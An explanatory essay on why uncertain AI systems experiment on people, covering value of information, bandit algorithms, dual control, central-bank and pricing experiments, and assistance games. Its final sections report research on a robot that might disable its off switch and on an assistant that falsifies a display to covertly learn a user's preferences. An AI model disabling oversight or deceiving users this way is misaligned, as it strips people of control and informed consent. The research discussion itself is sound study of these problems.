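# Why uncertain AI systems experiment on people and institutions, and how this can be limited

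## What information is worth to an agent that is unsure

An AI system that deals with people rarely knows how they will react to it. It can learn by watching what they do, or it can act on them partly to see what happens. Decision theorists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when acting to learn is worthwhile. Their central tool is the value of information, which is how much better an agent (anything that picks actions to reach a goal) expects to do if it can learn something before it decides. The calculation is the same whether the agent is learning about a slot machine or a customer, but the customer has interests of their own and may never have agreed to an experiment.

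The owner of a meal and grocery delivery app wanted to win back about 8.8 million people who had stopped using it, and assigned nine in ten of them to software from the marketing company aampe. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026), by Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, all aampe employees, describes how the software worked. For each person, it combined parts that marketers had written, such as a greeting and an offer, into a message. It chose an hour and a channel (push notification, e-mail or text message), sent the message, recorded whether the person opened the app or bought anything, and adjusted its later choices.

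Marketers kept supplying new parts for four months and then left the software alone for seven. The remaining tenth of users got the app's ordinary messages. Compared with that group, the number of days on which a person opened the app from a notification was 65% higher in the first phase and 57% higher in the second. Purchases and similar actions increased by only 0.3% in the first phase and 0.2% in the second, where the margin of error was 0.27 either way, so there may have been no effect. The gains were also shrinking by the end. Still, the program kept experimenting on millions of people and learning from their responses for seven months with nobody actively managing it.

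### Beliefs, payoffs and two messages

Suppose a system must send one of two messages to each of many people, one person at a time. Message A has a known response rate of 50%. Message B is new, and the system estimates that its response rate is equally likely to be 70% or 20%.

The expected payoff of an act is its average payoff across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. For A it is 0.5 responses per person, and for B it is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.45. B has the lower expected payoff, so a system that maximized only the next person's expected response would send A. It would then send A to everyone else, because sending A gives it no information about B.

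If it does send B to somebody, Bayes' rule says how its beliefs should change. For a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $x$,

$$P(h\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(x)}.$$

A response raises the probability that B is the good message from 0.5 to 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78, and raises B's expected success rate to 0.59. Silence lowers the probability to about 0.27 and the expected rate to 0.34. The system should switch to B after a response and go back to A after silence, at least if it has to make its final choice at that point.

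How much is that worth? Write $\theta$ for the unknown fact, $a$ for an act and $u(a,\theta)$ for the payoff. The value of perfect information compares an agent that will learn $\theta$ before it chooses with one that has to choose now:

$$\mathrm{VPI}=E_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big]-\max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

An agent that knew whether B was good or bad would get 0.7 responses per person by sending B if it was good and 0.5 by sending A if B was bad, for an average of 0.6. Without that knowledge it gets 0.5, so perfect information is worth 0.1 responses per person.

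One person's reaction is only a sample, a noisy hint about $\theta$. The value of sample information puts the hint $x$ in place of the truth:

$$\mathrm{VSI}=E_x\big[\max_a E[u(a,\theta)\mid x]\big]-\max_a E\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

A single trial of B gets a response with probability 0.45, which leads to a response rate of 0.59 for later people. With probability 0.55 it gets no response, and the rate goes back to 0.5. The average rate is 0.54, so the trial is worth 0.04 more responses for each later person than the original 0.5.

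Neither quantity can be negative for a single agent if getting the information doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff. Let $a^*$ be the best act without the information. Whatever $x$ turns out to be, the agent can still choose $a^*$, so the best act given $x$ has an expected payoff at least as high as that of $a^*$ given $x$. Averaging over all possible $x$ preserves this inequality, so the expected payoff of deciding after seeing $x$ is at least as high as that of choosing $a^*$ without seeing it. Perfect information is the special case in which $x$ reveals $\theta$.

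Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published the proof in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Information is worth nothing when no possible result would change the agent's choice, so an agent that seeks information for its value looks into only what might change what it does next. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, point out that most of the information available in realistic settings has no use. Their preliminary results suggest that people learn to estimate what information will earn them, rather than seeking it for its own sake.

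The theorem is also about averages, and a particular result can mislead. There is a one in ten chance that B is bad and the first person responds anyway. A system that then switched to B for good would lose 0.3 responses per later person. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) distinguishes the value of information before anyone has seen it from its value afterwards, as judged by the agent that has just seen it. In the example, the value afterwards is about 0.09 per later person if the first person responds and zero if they don't, which averages to the 0.04 above.

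### When looking is not free

Information comes "at no cost" only if getting it takes no money, time or opportunity, and if observing doesn't change anything the later choice depends on, as Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now*. Skyrms illustrates the second requirement with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Trials on people can violate this requirement too. Someone who gets a clumsy message may mute all notifications, in which case the trial has changed what it was meant to measure.

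Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional reply to apparent exceptions to the theory, which is that they leave out a cost of learning, and that the theory works as before once this cost is included. This reply is sound, but the agent calculates with its own payoffs, so it counts a cost to the person it experiments on only if those payoffs include that person's interests.

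Ahmed and Salow raise a stranger objection. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, which a glance can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. The evidence therefore favours even whenever the true position is odd, and odd whenever it is even. A person who can buy a 60-cent bet on either, paying a dollar if it wins, will buy the losing one every time they look first, so they do better not to look. The argument assumes that the viewer cannot tell exactly what evidence they have received, which other philosophers dispute. A program that logs "opened" or "not opened" usually doesn't have this problem, so the lit match example is more relevant to the systems at issue here.

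The theorem also covers only a single agent. When several agents watch one another, an agent can end up worse off by learning something, because the others change what they do.

### Why a long line of people strengthens the incentive

Sending B to one person loses 0.05 responses in expectation, the gap between 0.5 and 0.45, and gains 0.04 for each person who comes later. The trial is a slight net loss if one person is still to come, but a net gain if two are, because it then gains 0.08. With a thousand still to come, it gains 40 responses. The system can also run more than one trial. If it sends B to ten people before it settles, the expected loss is half a response and the gain is about 0.09 for each later person. Over the next thousand people, that is 90 of the 100 extra responses that perfect information would bring. The expected loss depends on how many people the system experiments on,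 while the gain also grows with the number who come later.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares a roadside billboard with an advertisement on a website. Every driver sees the same billboard, and it may change only once every few months, so a bad choice does lasting damage and data come slowly. A website can show each visitor something different and record what each one does. A large online service can therefore try an option on a few visitors, with very little lost if it fails, and use what it learns on many later ones.

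The person who receives B bears the expected loss of 0.05, which is the average of a success rate 0.3 lower than with A if B is bad and 0.2 higher if B is good. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats this as an externality, a side effect that future users impose on the current one, because the system would pass over the option that looks best only to benefit future users. The description fits a medical treatment or a search result, where success is good for the person. It fits marketing less well, because a click is a success for the sender and the calculation doesn't measure whether the person who clicked is better off.

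*Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that the burden may also fall more heavily on some subgroups of patients than on others. It adds that always giving patients the treatment that currently looks best would slow learning, and that the resulting lack of knowledge is also unfair. Raghavan and colleagues proved that a minority can do worse because a majority uses the same learning system, even though the system then has more data. In a variant of their example, the majority's presence helps the minority instead, and no algorithm can secure the better outcome in both cases.

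The same paper also contains the best reason to think that deliberate trials are sometimes unnecessary. If the people a system serves differ enough from one another, a system that always takes the option that looks best will still see varied results, and in the paper's model it does almost as well as any system could. The incentive to experiment is strong only where a system can't learn what matters from the ordinary differences among people.

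### Learning by watching and learning by trying

Passive learning means updating on whatever happens, without choosing actions for what they will reveal. A system that always sends the message that looks best and updates on the replies is still learning passively. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the purest form, in which the learner is given the data and only has to generalise from them. Probing means acting on a person, group or organisation in order to learn from the reaction. Exploration, the wider term, means choosing an option that looks worse now because its result will improve later choices.

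A learner that doesn't explore can get stuck on a poor option. Russo and colleagues simulated a choice among three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A "greedy" program, which always chose the option that looked best so far, sometimes had early luck with the worst one and never switched.

The standard remedy is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and balances exploration against using the best option known so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic problem, in which the program observes only the result of the option it chose. For example, a news site finds out only whether a visitor clicked on the headline it showed, and a shop finds out only whether a customer bought at the price it asked. Bandit algorithms were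 originally meant to get useful data from medical trials while harming as few patients as possible.

Three of these algorithms come up again and again:

- Epsilon-greedy takes the current favourite most of the time and, with a small probability (epsilon), picks an option at random.
- Upper confidence bound methods add to each option's average result a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as trials accumulate, and take the option with the highest total.
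- Thompson sampling, which the delivery app's software used, draws one plausible success rate for each option from its current beliefs and takes the highest. Each option's chance of selection then equals the probability that it is the best one.

Russo and colleagues illustrate the difference between epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling with a program that has tried two options a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. In its random trials, epsilon-greedy picks the second option, which is almost certainly inferior, as often as the third, which might be excellent. Thompson sampling picks the first option with a probability of about 0.82, the third with a probability of about 0.18, and the second almost never.

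None of these methods calculates the value of information directly. A Bayes-optimal agent in effect does, because it holds probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule, and picks the plan with the highest expected payoff, counting what it will learn. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the full calculation is computationally intractable and that Thompson sampling is a common approximation. In the small example, if only one person is left in line, a Bayes-optimal agent sends A because nobody remains to benefit from a trial, while Thompson sampling still sends B half the time.

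### Fixed tests, self-adjusting algorithms and planning agents

An A/B test compares two or more fixed versions by assigning people to them at random. Someone writes the versions, decides how many people will see each, and reads the result at the end. In an adaptive experiment, the assignment changes as results arrive, so a version that does badly early on reaches fewer people.

Slivkins's textbook gives a rough measure of how much adaptation reduces regret, the shortfall against always using the best option. If a program tests every option equally for a set period and then commits to the winner, much as a company does with an A/B test, the upper bound on its regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of people. Good adaptive methods lower the bound to about $\sqrt{T}$. For a million people, the two bounds are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

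The language-learning company Duolingo has used both kinds on the same people. It tests new practice reminders on a small number of learners and adds only the best to its pool. A program used to pick reminders from the pool at random, but the company's engineers then built a bandit algorithm to choose one for each learner each day. Duolingo has released data from the system on 200 million reminders sent over 35 days, including whether the learner responded within two hours.

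The delivery app's trial also had one kind of experiment inside another. People designed the outer test, which kept a fixed 90-to-10 split between aampe's software and ordinary messages. Within the larger group, the software ran millions of its own trials. Jeunen and colleagues call the programs "agents", but marketers wrote the message parts, and engineers defined the payoff and programmed the software to explore. The software decided only who got which combination, and when.

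Bird, Barocas and colleagues argued in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that autonomous experimentation raises questions that earlier large-scale tests on users did not, including its resistance to some common mitigations. An agent that plans experiments as a means to a goal goes further, because it doesn't need to be given a list of options or a rule for exploring. It plans a trial whenever it expects the knowledge gained to help its goal more than the trial itself sets the goal back. If told to raise a shop's profits, it might raise one price for an hour to see who still buys, or send a supplier an odd request to find out how the supplier handles complaints. A reviewer can read the design of a fixed test before anyone is exposed to it, and can at least read a bandit algorithm's list of options, but a planning agent may not settle on its experiment until it is already dealing with the people concerned.

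## Why the best plan can include an experiment

Engineers described agents that plan experiments long before anyone built one to deal with customers. Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action on an imperfectly understood system can both steer the system and produce evidence about how it works. He called this dual control. For example, a driver who taps the brakes on an icy road slows the car a little and also finds out how much grip the tyres have.

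*Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) distinguishes two kinds of controller. A "feedback" controller uses every measurement it has taken so far but chooses each action as if no more were coming, so it learns from its actions only by accident. A "closed-loop" controller also takes future measurements into account, so it can choose an action because of what the action will reveal.

### Putting beliefs into the plan

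The usual tool for planning over many steps is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of a situation as the immediate payoff plus the value of the situation that comes next, given the best choice of action. For an agent that is unsure how the world works, the situation has to include what the agent believes. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, write the equation for an agent with two rival models of the world. In compressed form it is

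$$V(s,\alpha)=\max_{v}\Big\{r(s,v)+\beta\,E\big[V\big(s',\,B(\alpha,s')\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $\alpha$ is the probability the agent gives to one of the two models, $v$ is its action and $r$ is the immediate payoff. The discount factor $\beta$ is what a payoff one period later is worth relative to the same payoff now. $E$ averages over both models, weighted by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and over the random outcomes within each. $B$ is Bayes' rule, so $B(\alpha,s')$ is the agent's belief after it sees the next state, $s'$.

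Learning enters through that last term. The action influences $s'$, and $s'$ determines the next belief, so the agent can make its future more valuable by picking an action whose results will help it tell the models apart. Cogley and colleagues also solve a version in which the belief stays where it is:

$$\tilde W(s,\alpha)=\max_{v}\Big\{r(s,v)+\beta\,E\big[\tilde W(s',\,\alpha)\big]\Big\}.$$

An agent that uses this equation is a passive learner. It plans as though its beliefs will never change, updates $\alpha$ by Bayes' rule when $s'$ arrives, and then plans again on the same false assumption. If $W$ is its actual average payoff, then $V-W$ is the value of deliberate experimentation. The experimental part of the policy is the difference between the passive learner's actions and those of the agent that plans for future learning. $V$ can't be lower than $W$, because that agent could always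 copy the passive learner.

In the earlier example, message A has a 50% response rate, and message B has a rate of either 70% or 20%, at even odds. With three people to message, the passive learner sends A to all three and expects 1.5 responses. The agent that plans ahead tries B on the first person and expects 1.53 responses in total, so $V-W$ is 0.03.

### Caution and probing

Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976), Bar-Shalom and Tse approximated an agent's expected cost as a sum of three parts:

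$$J=J_D+J_C+J_P.$$

The deterministic part, $J_D$, is the loss the plan would incur if the agent's best estimates were exactly right. The caution part, $J_C$, comes from uncertainty that the present action can't reduce, although the action affects how much loss that uncertainty causes. The probing part, $J_P$, comes from the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions, and the present action can reduce this uncertainty.

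Bar-Shalom and Tse give the example of a controller that has two moves in which to hold a quantity near zero while a steady force pushes it upwards. The controller has only a rough estimate of its lever's strength, −0.5 with a variance of 0.5, so the lever might even work backwards. If it ignored this uncertainty, it would first set the lever at 2.53. A larger setting makes the outcome harder to predict, which raises the caution cost, but it also makes the lever's effect stand out from the background noise, which lowers the probing cost. The caution cost rose much faster than the probing cost fell, and the total cost was lowest at a setting of 1.33. Bar-Shalom and Tse then ran 10,000 simulations at each setting they tried, and estimated the true optimum at 1.63. On balance, uncertainty should make this controller choose a smaller first setting than it would if it ignored the uncertainty.

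They tried seven versions of the problem and report that caution outweighed probing in six. In the seventh, the best guess for the lever's strength was zero. A controller that ignores future learning has no reason to pull a lever that does nothing on average, and it can't learn what the lever does without pulling it. Four of the methods they compared left the lever at zero, at an average cost of 24.1. The controller with the explicit probing term set it at 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.7, close to the lowest possible cost of 17.6.

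Probing was therefore most valuable where the action that looked best would have revealed nothing. At the other extreme, Tse describes a class of problems in which the agent knows how the system works and is unsure only of its current position, and no action changes how much it will learn. The best controller for those problems never probes, however unsure it is.

### A seller who stops learning

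Even an agent that plans perfectly may never find out the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. If the seller has only a few prices to choose from, this is a bandit problem. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. He found that the seller may instead stop experimenting and charge the wrong price permanently.

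The two messages show how an optimal policy can do this. Suppose the line of people is endless, but each person's response is worth 0.9 times as much as the previous person's. All later people together then count 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times as much as the present one. If $q$ is the probability that B is the good message, sending B loses $0.3-0.5q$ responses now, on average. At best, a single trial would reveal whether B is good, which would gain an average of $0.2q$ responses for each later person, or $9 \times 0.2q = 1.8q$ in all. When $q$ is below 0.13, even this gain is smaller than the loss, so the trial can't be worthwhile.

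Two silences in a row lower $q$ from 0.5 to 0.12. If B is the good message, its first two recipients will both stay silent 9% of the time, so an agent following the optimal policy will abandon the better message in at least 9% of such cases. It can never correct the mistake, because A's results contain no information about B. A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.015, and it takes five silences in a row at the start to reach it.

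Rothschild's seller had a short list of prices, but the same problem can arise when the seller may charge any price in a range and knows that one of two demand curves is correct. Harrison and colleagues note that Andrew McLennan showed this in 1984. His result depends on the discounting.

A short-sighted seller, who always charges the price that looks best for the next customer, gets stuck much more easily. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand curves. On the steep curve a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ at price $p$, and on the flat one with probability $0.8-0.3p$. The best price is 0.78 if the steep curve is correct and 1.33 if the flat one is. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. A short-sighted seller who gives the flat curve a probability of 0.67 charges 1. Sales at that price are equally likely on either curve,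 so the seller's belief never changes and the price stays at 1. This earns 8% less than the best price would if the steep curve is correct, and 6% less if the flat one is.

This happens often. Harrison and colleagues proved that if a seller's belief starts below 0.67, it can't jump past that value and must end up either at 0.67 or at zero. Bayes' rule also implies that the seller's average final belief equals the starting one. For a seller who starts at 0.5, the chance of ending up stuck is therefore 0.5 divided by 0.67, or three in four. In their simulations, the short-sighted seller had lost the equivalent of 27 customers' profit after 500 customers, and the losses kept growing.

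A simple rule fixed the problem. Whenever the seller's belief came close to 0.67, the seller charged a test price well away from 1. Firms run similar price tests on real shoppers. With the best settings, the total loss over 2,000 customers was about four customers' profit, and in this case the experiment was worth far more than it cost. This matters to companies that lend money or issue credit cards, because many of them set prices in roughly the short-sighted way, according to Harrison and colleagues.

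### A central bank with two theories

The seller in this example learns only from the prices they set, whereas a central bank learns from every shock that hits the economy. This difference greatly affects the value of the bank's experiments.

Cogley and colleagues imagine an American central bank in the early 1960s that is unsure which of two models is right. In the first, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, an extra percentage point of inflation lowers unemployment by about 0.28 of a point, even if everyone expects it. In the second, associated with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so inflation that the bank plans and the public expects has no effect on it. Both models fit American data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well, but a bank that believed the first would raise inflation whenever unemployment was high, while one that believed the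 second would always aim for zero inflation.

The bank dislikes both inflation and unemployment, but gives unemployment ten times the weight. Cogley and colleagues computed its best policy twice, once with the equation that allows for future learning and once with the equation that doesn't, and simulated both policies. The policies were so alike that the lines for $V$ and $W$ are indistinguishable on one graph. The experimenting bank raised inflation somewhat more than the other bank did when unemployment was high, which is when a stimulus is most useful if it works, and less when unemployment was low.

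The bank also learned a little faster when it experimented. Starting from even odds, with unemployment at its natural rate, and if Samuelson and Solow were right, the bank's belief came within 0.01 of the truth after a median of 39 quarters with deliberate experiments and 45 without. If Lucas was right, the medians were 87 and 93 quarters. Across all the cases tested, experimenting shortened the wait by about 10%, or two years. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) explain in the published version of the paper that deliberate experiments added so little because random shocks are big enough to provide plenty of unintentional ones.

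The bank also learns from its ordinary policy. If it leans towards Samuelson and Solow, that policy keeps moving inflation up and down, and the results soon show whether unemployment responds. A bank that is 99% sure of Lucas keeps inflation near zero, so it can learn only from shocks. If it is wrong, it takes a median of 267 quarters, or nearly 67 years, to find out. Deliberate experiments shorten this only to 247 quarters, because a bank that is almost certain has little reason to run them.

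Experimenting does have some benefit. In ten-year simulations in which Lucas was right, average inflation was up to 38% higher under the passive policy than under the experimenting one, because the passive bank took longer to give up on a stimulus that didn't work. This hardly affects the bank's own measure of performance, which gives inflation very little weight. The two models are also easier to tell apart than real rival models would be. Cogley and colleagues gave the bank exact knowledge of both models and left it unsure only about which one was true, which they say substantially understates how hard the real problem is.

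Svensson and Williams (2007), in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty*, reached a similar result with a different model. Their policymaker has an instrument whose effect on the economy is either strong (−1.5) or weak (−0.5) and occasionally switches between the two. They compared a policymaker that never updates its beliefs, one that learns passively and one that experiments optimally. Most of the improvement came from passive learning. A bolder policy makes it easier to tell whether the effect is strong or weak, because it widens the gap between the outcomes the two possibilities predict. The gap is 0.8 at a setting of 0.8 and 1.4 at a setting of 1.4, while the random noise has a standard deviation of 1. In most versions of the model, however, experimenting in this way improved results only slightly.

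Some economists object to such experiments on principle. Cogley and colleagues quote Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, who wrote that nobody experiments on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". They also quote Lucas, who wanted to be confident in a programme before running it "at the expense of our neighbors". Cogley and colleagues suggest that Blinder and Lucas may have doubted whether the right model was on the bank's list, and add that a badly designed experiment can easily do worse than none. Lucas's remark raises another difficulty, because the bank's equation adds up gains and losses over the whole economy regardless of who bears them.

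### When the agent distrusts its own models

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had developed methods for decision makers who suspect that their models are wrong. Roughly, such a decision maker looks for the policy that does best if the model is wrong in the most damaging way, within some limit. *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and colleagues, 2008), which Hansen and Sargent co-wrote, applied these methods to the same central bank.

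The bank now has two worries. Each of its models may be inaccurate, and so may the probabilities it assigns to them. Cogley and colleagues found that guarding against the first problem changes the policy differently from guarding against the second. This makes sense because inaccurate models make a test's result hard to interpret, since neither model may predict it properly, while a test is just as informative if only the probabilities are wrong. Whether the bank should experiment more or less therefore depends partly on which kind of error it is guarding against.

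In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2024), Lanzani studies an agent that worries less about its models being wrong the better they have explained past observations. In the long run, the agent may behave like an ordinary maximizer of expected payoff or keep guarding against the worst case, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with its models. Its behaviour can also cycle, so the agent could go from bold to cautious and back without any change in its goal.

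A firm can also set prices without using probabilities. In *Guarantees in Price Experimentation* (2025), Malladi works out the best strategy for a firm that knows little about demand and wants the highest profit it can guarantee. Each period, the firm sets its price as if the true demand curve were the flattest possible line through the last price and the quantity sold at it. Prices and profits then rise step by step. The firm learns as it goes but, unlike a firm that explores, never has to accept a lower profit to gain information.

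### What makes experimenting more or less worthwhile

An experiment gives up some reward now for a benefit later, so an agent has more reason to run one if it cares more about the future or has a longer future ahead. For Harrison and colleagues' seller, each period is one customer, so a longer horizon means more customers. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (2014), Keskin and Zeevi proved that a seller who starts out knowing nothing about a straight-line demand curve must lose revenue that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of periods. With four times as many periods, the smallest possible loss doubles, so the cost of learning is a shrinking share of revenue.

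A larger population strengthens the incentive to experiment only if the agent can run its trial on a few people and apply what it learns to the rest, as an online service can. A central bank can't try a policy on one household in a thousand, because each quarter's policy reaches everybody. In a country with ten times as many people, both the harm and the benefit of an experiment would be ten times as large.

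The lesson from an experiment also has to stay true long enough to be useful. Svensson and Williams modeled a policy instrument whose strength switches between two levels. When the strength was about as likely to switch as to stay the same, learning was worth nothing, with or without experiments. Deliberate experiments became clearly worthwhile only when each level was nearly permanent or the difference between the two was extreme.

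Natural variation weakens the incentive to experiment, as the central bank's case shows, and some algorithms make use of this by learning from variation that would have occurred anyway. But the variation has to be relevant to the question. For example, shocks to unemployment can help a bank choose between two theories of unemployment.

Doubt is a reason to experiment only if resolving it could change a decision. Cogley and colleagues varied the weight a central bank gave to inflation relative to unemployment. When they raised it from a tenth to one, experimenting became more valuable, because a bank that didn't experiment now moved inflation less and so learned less by accident. The value fell when they raised the weight to sixteen, because such a bank would keep inflation close to zero under either theory, and finding out which was true would barely change its policy.

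Lasting effects can weaken or strengthen the incentive to experiment. A bad trial that is hard to undo keeps doing harm after it ends, which weakens the incentive. Svensson and Williams found that adding a direct penalty for large settings of the instrument, or for large changes in it, made experiments smaller and less valuable, while passive learning remained useful. They also found that experiments were more valuable when the state of the economy was more persistent, because the effects of mistakes lasted longer and knowledge that prevented them was worth more. In their model, however, the policymaker can always counter a mistake in the next period. A shop can't do that if its test price drives a customer away for good, and the Bellman equation would count that loss only if the shop's state $s$ included how many customers it had left.

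Finally, people may notice that someone is learning from them. A customer who expects today's purchase to raise tomorrow's price may refuse an offer they would otherwise accept. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that a seller facing such buyers often does best by posting prices from which it learns nothing useful. To stop a buyer from sending misleading signals, the seller may even start with a price below the lowest value the buyer could place on the product. Because strategic reactions are poor evidence, the seller has less to gain by provoking them.

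### Planning with approximations

Hardly any agent can solve the full equation. An exact solution requires finding the best action for every combination of a state and a belief, and Tse points out that a complete description of the belief may be infinitely large or may grow with every observation. Cogley and colleagues kept the problem manageable by reducing the bank's doubt to one number, $\alpha$. Svensson and Williams could compute the optimal policy only for small models. Even the problem of the seller with two possible demand curves was still unsolved in 2010.

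Real systems therefore use shortcuts. They may learn passively, follow a rule such as Thompson sampling, or run a test whenever learning stalls, as Harrison and colleagues' seller does. A good shortcut can perform nearly as well as the optimum, and the seller's rule worked so well that Harrison and colleagues saw no practical point in looking for the exact solution.

A planning shortcut can also lead an agent to experiment too much or too little. In six of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, their approximate planner did slightly worse than a method that allowed for uncertainty but ignored future learning. In one of those six, there was no penalty for missing the target on the first move, so that move was a good chance to learn. The best first setting of the lever was 0.85, but the planner chose 0.08, although it was designed to probe.

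## Agents that are unsure what people want

The seller and the central bank knew what they were trying to achieve and were unsure only how the world would respond. An assistant working for someone may also be unsure what its goal should be. It has to infer the person's wishes from what they say and do, and it can often choose what they react to. A driverless car, for example, can edge towards the next lane to find out whether the driver there will give way, and experiments have tested this with human drivers.

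### A goal that only one side knows

Computer scientists model this uncertainty with an assistance game, in which an AI assistant shares a person's goal but must learn what that goal is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) writes the shared payoff as $R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^A$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $\theta$ is the person's preferences, which are fixed and known only to the person. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities based on what the person does. Because both players gain from a higher $R$, the assistant can benefit from asking questions and the person from answering them, even if no rule requires it. The paper cites a 2020 experiment in which neural networks that learned to play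 such a game developed ways of seeking and sharing information, including questions and answers.

Uncertainty about a goal affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent can learn more about the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent with no way of learning more can replace all the payoffs it considers possible with their average without changing how it acts. In an assistance game, the agent can learn more from the person, so it misses useful information if it settles for the average.

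### What it is worth to let a person decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out this value for a very simple case. A robot is considering an act that would be worth $U$ to its owner, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once without giving the owner a say, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the act and wait, and the owner then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. An owner who knows $U$ and chooses sensibly will allow the act only if $U$ is positive. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, waiting gains

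$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0).$$

This is the value of perfect information for a choice between an act worth $U$ and one worth 0. The robot only needs to know whether $U$ is positive, and it learns this from the owner's decision.

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the owner allows the act if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once. If the robot were certain that $U$ was +10, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to prefer waiting.

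The benefit of waiting depends on the owner's judgment. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing about $U$ and gain nothing by waiting. In the example, if the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6-10e$, which is better than acting immediately only if $e$ is below 0.4, the probability that the act is bad. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot does better to defer only if the owner is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. For example, a robot that is 95% sure its act is good gains by deferring only if the owner is wrong less than 5% of the time.

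Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related proof that, if the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

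The robot in this game can learn about $U$ only by letting the owner decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. Suppose a trial on the owner would reveal $U$ exactly but leave the owner 1 point worse off. The trial is worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is less than the 6 from deferring to an owner who is never wrong. But if the owner is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worth only 4, and the trial is the better choice even for a robot that counts only the owner's interests. The less reliable people's judgment is, the more such a robot gains by experimenting on them instead of asking them.

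### Hiding information to learn what someone likes

Such a trial may involve misleading the person. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant that shares a person's goal could ever have a reason to keep information from them. They call an action observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state of the world could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, but not the first from the second.

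In the paper's main example of a hidden test, a user has to pick one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. Some computers are built for graphics processors (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs), made by Intel or AMD. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the user. The two machines the user is choosing between now both have CPUs, so the user's choice would reveal only which brand they like. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of them appears to be a GPU machine.

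Emmons and colleagues set the payoff for a suitable machine at 1 for the first job and 10 for the later one. If all the possible preferences are equally likely, an honest display gets the user the preferred brand, worth 1, and leaves the assistant to guess for the later job, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant alters the display, the user picks the type of machine they like and gets the preferred brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant then knows which type to choose for the later job, which is worth 10, for a total of 10.5. It gives up half a point on the first job to gain five on the later one, and the user doesn't know there was an experiment.

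Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games, including this one, the best result requires either the assistant to interfere in this way or the person to sometimes choose something other than what they would naturally prefer. This remains true if the assistant has no private information, and even if it can send the person any message.

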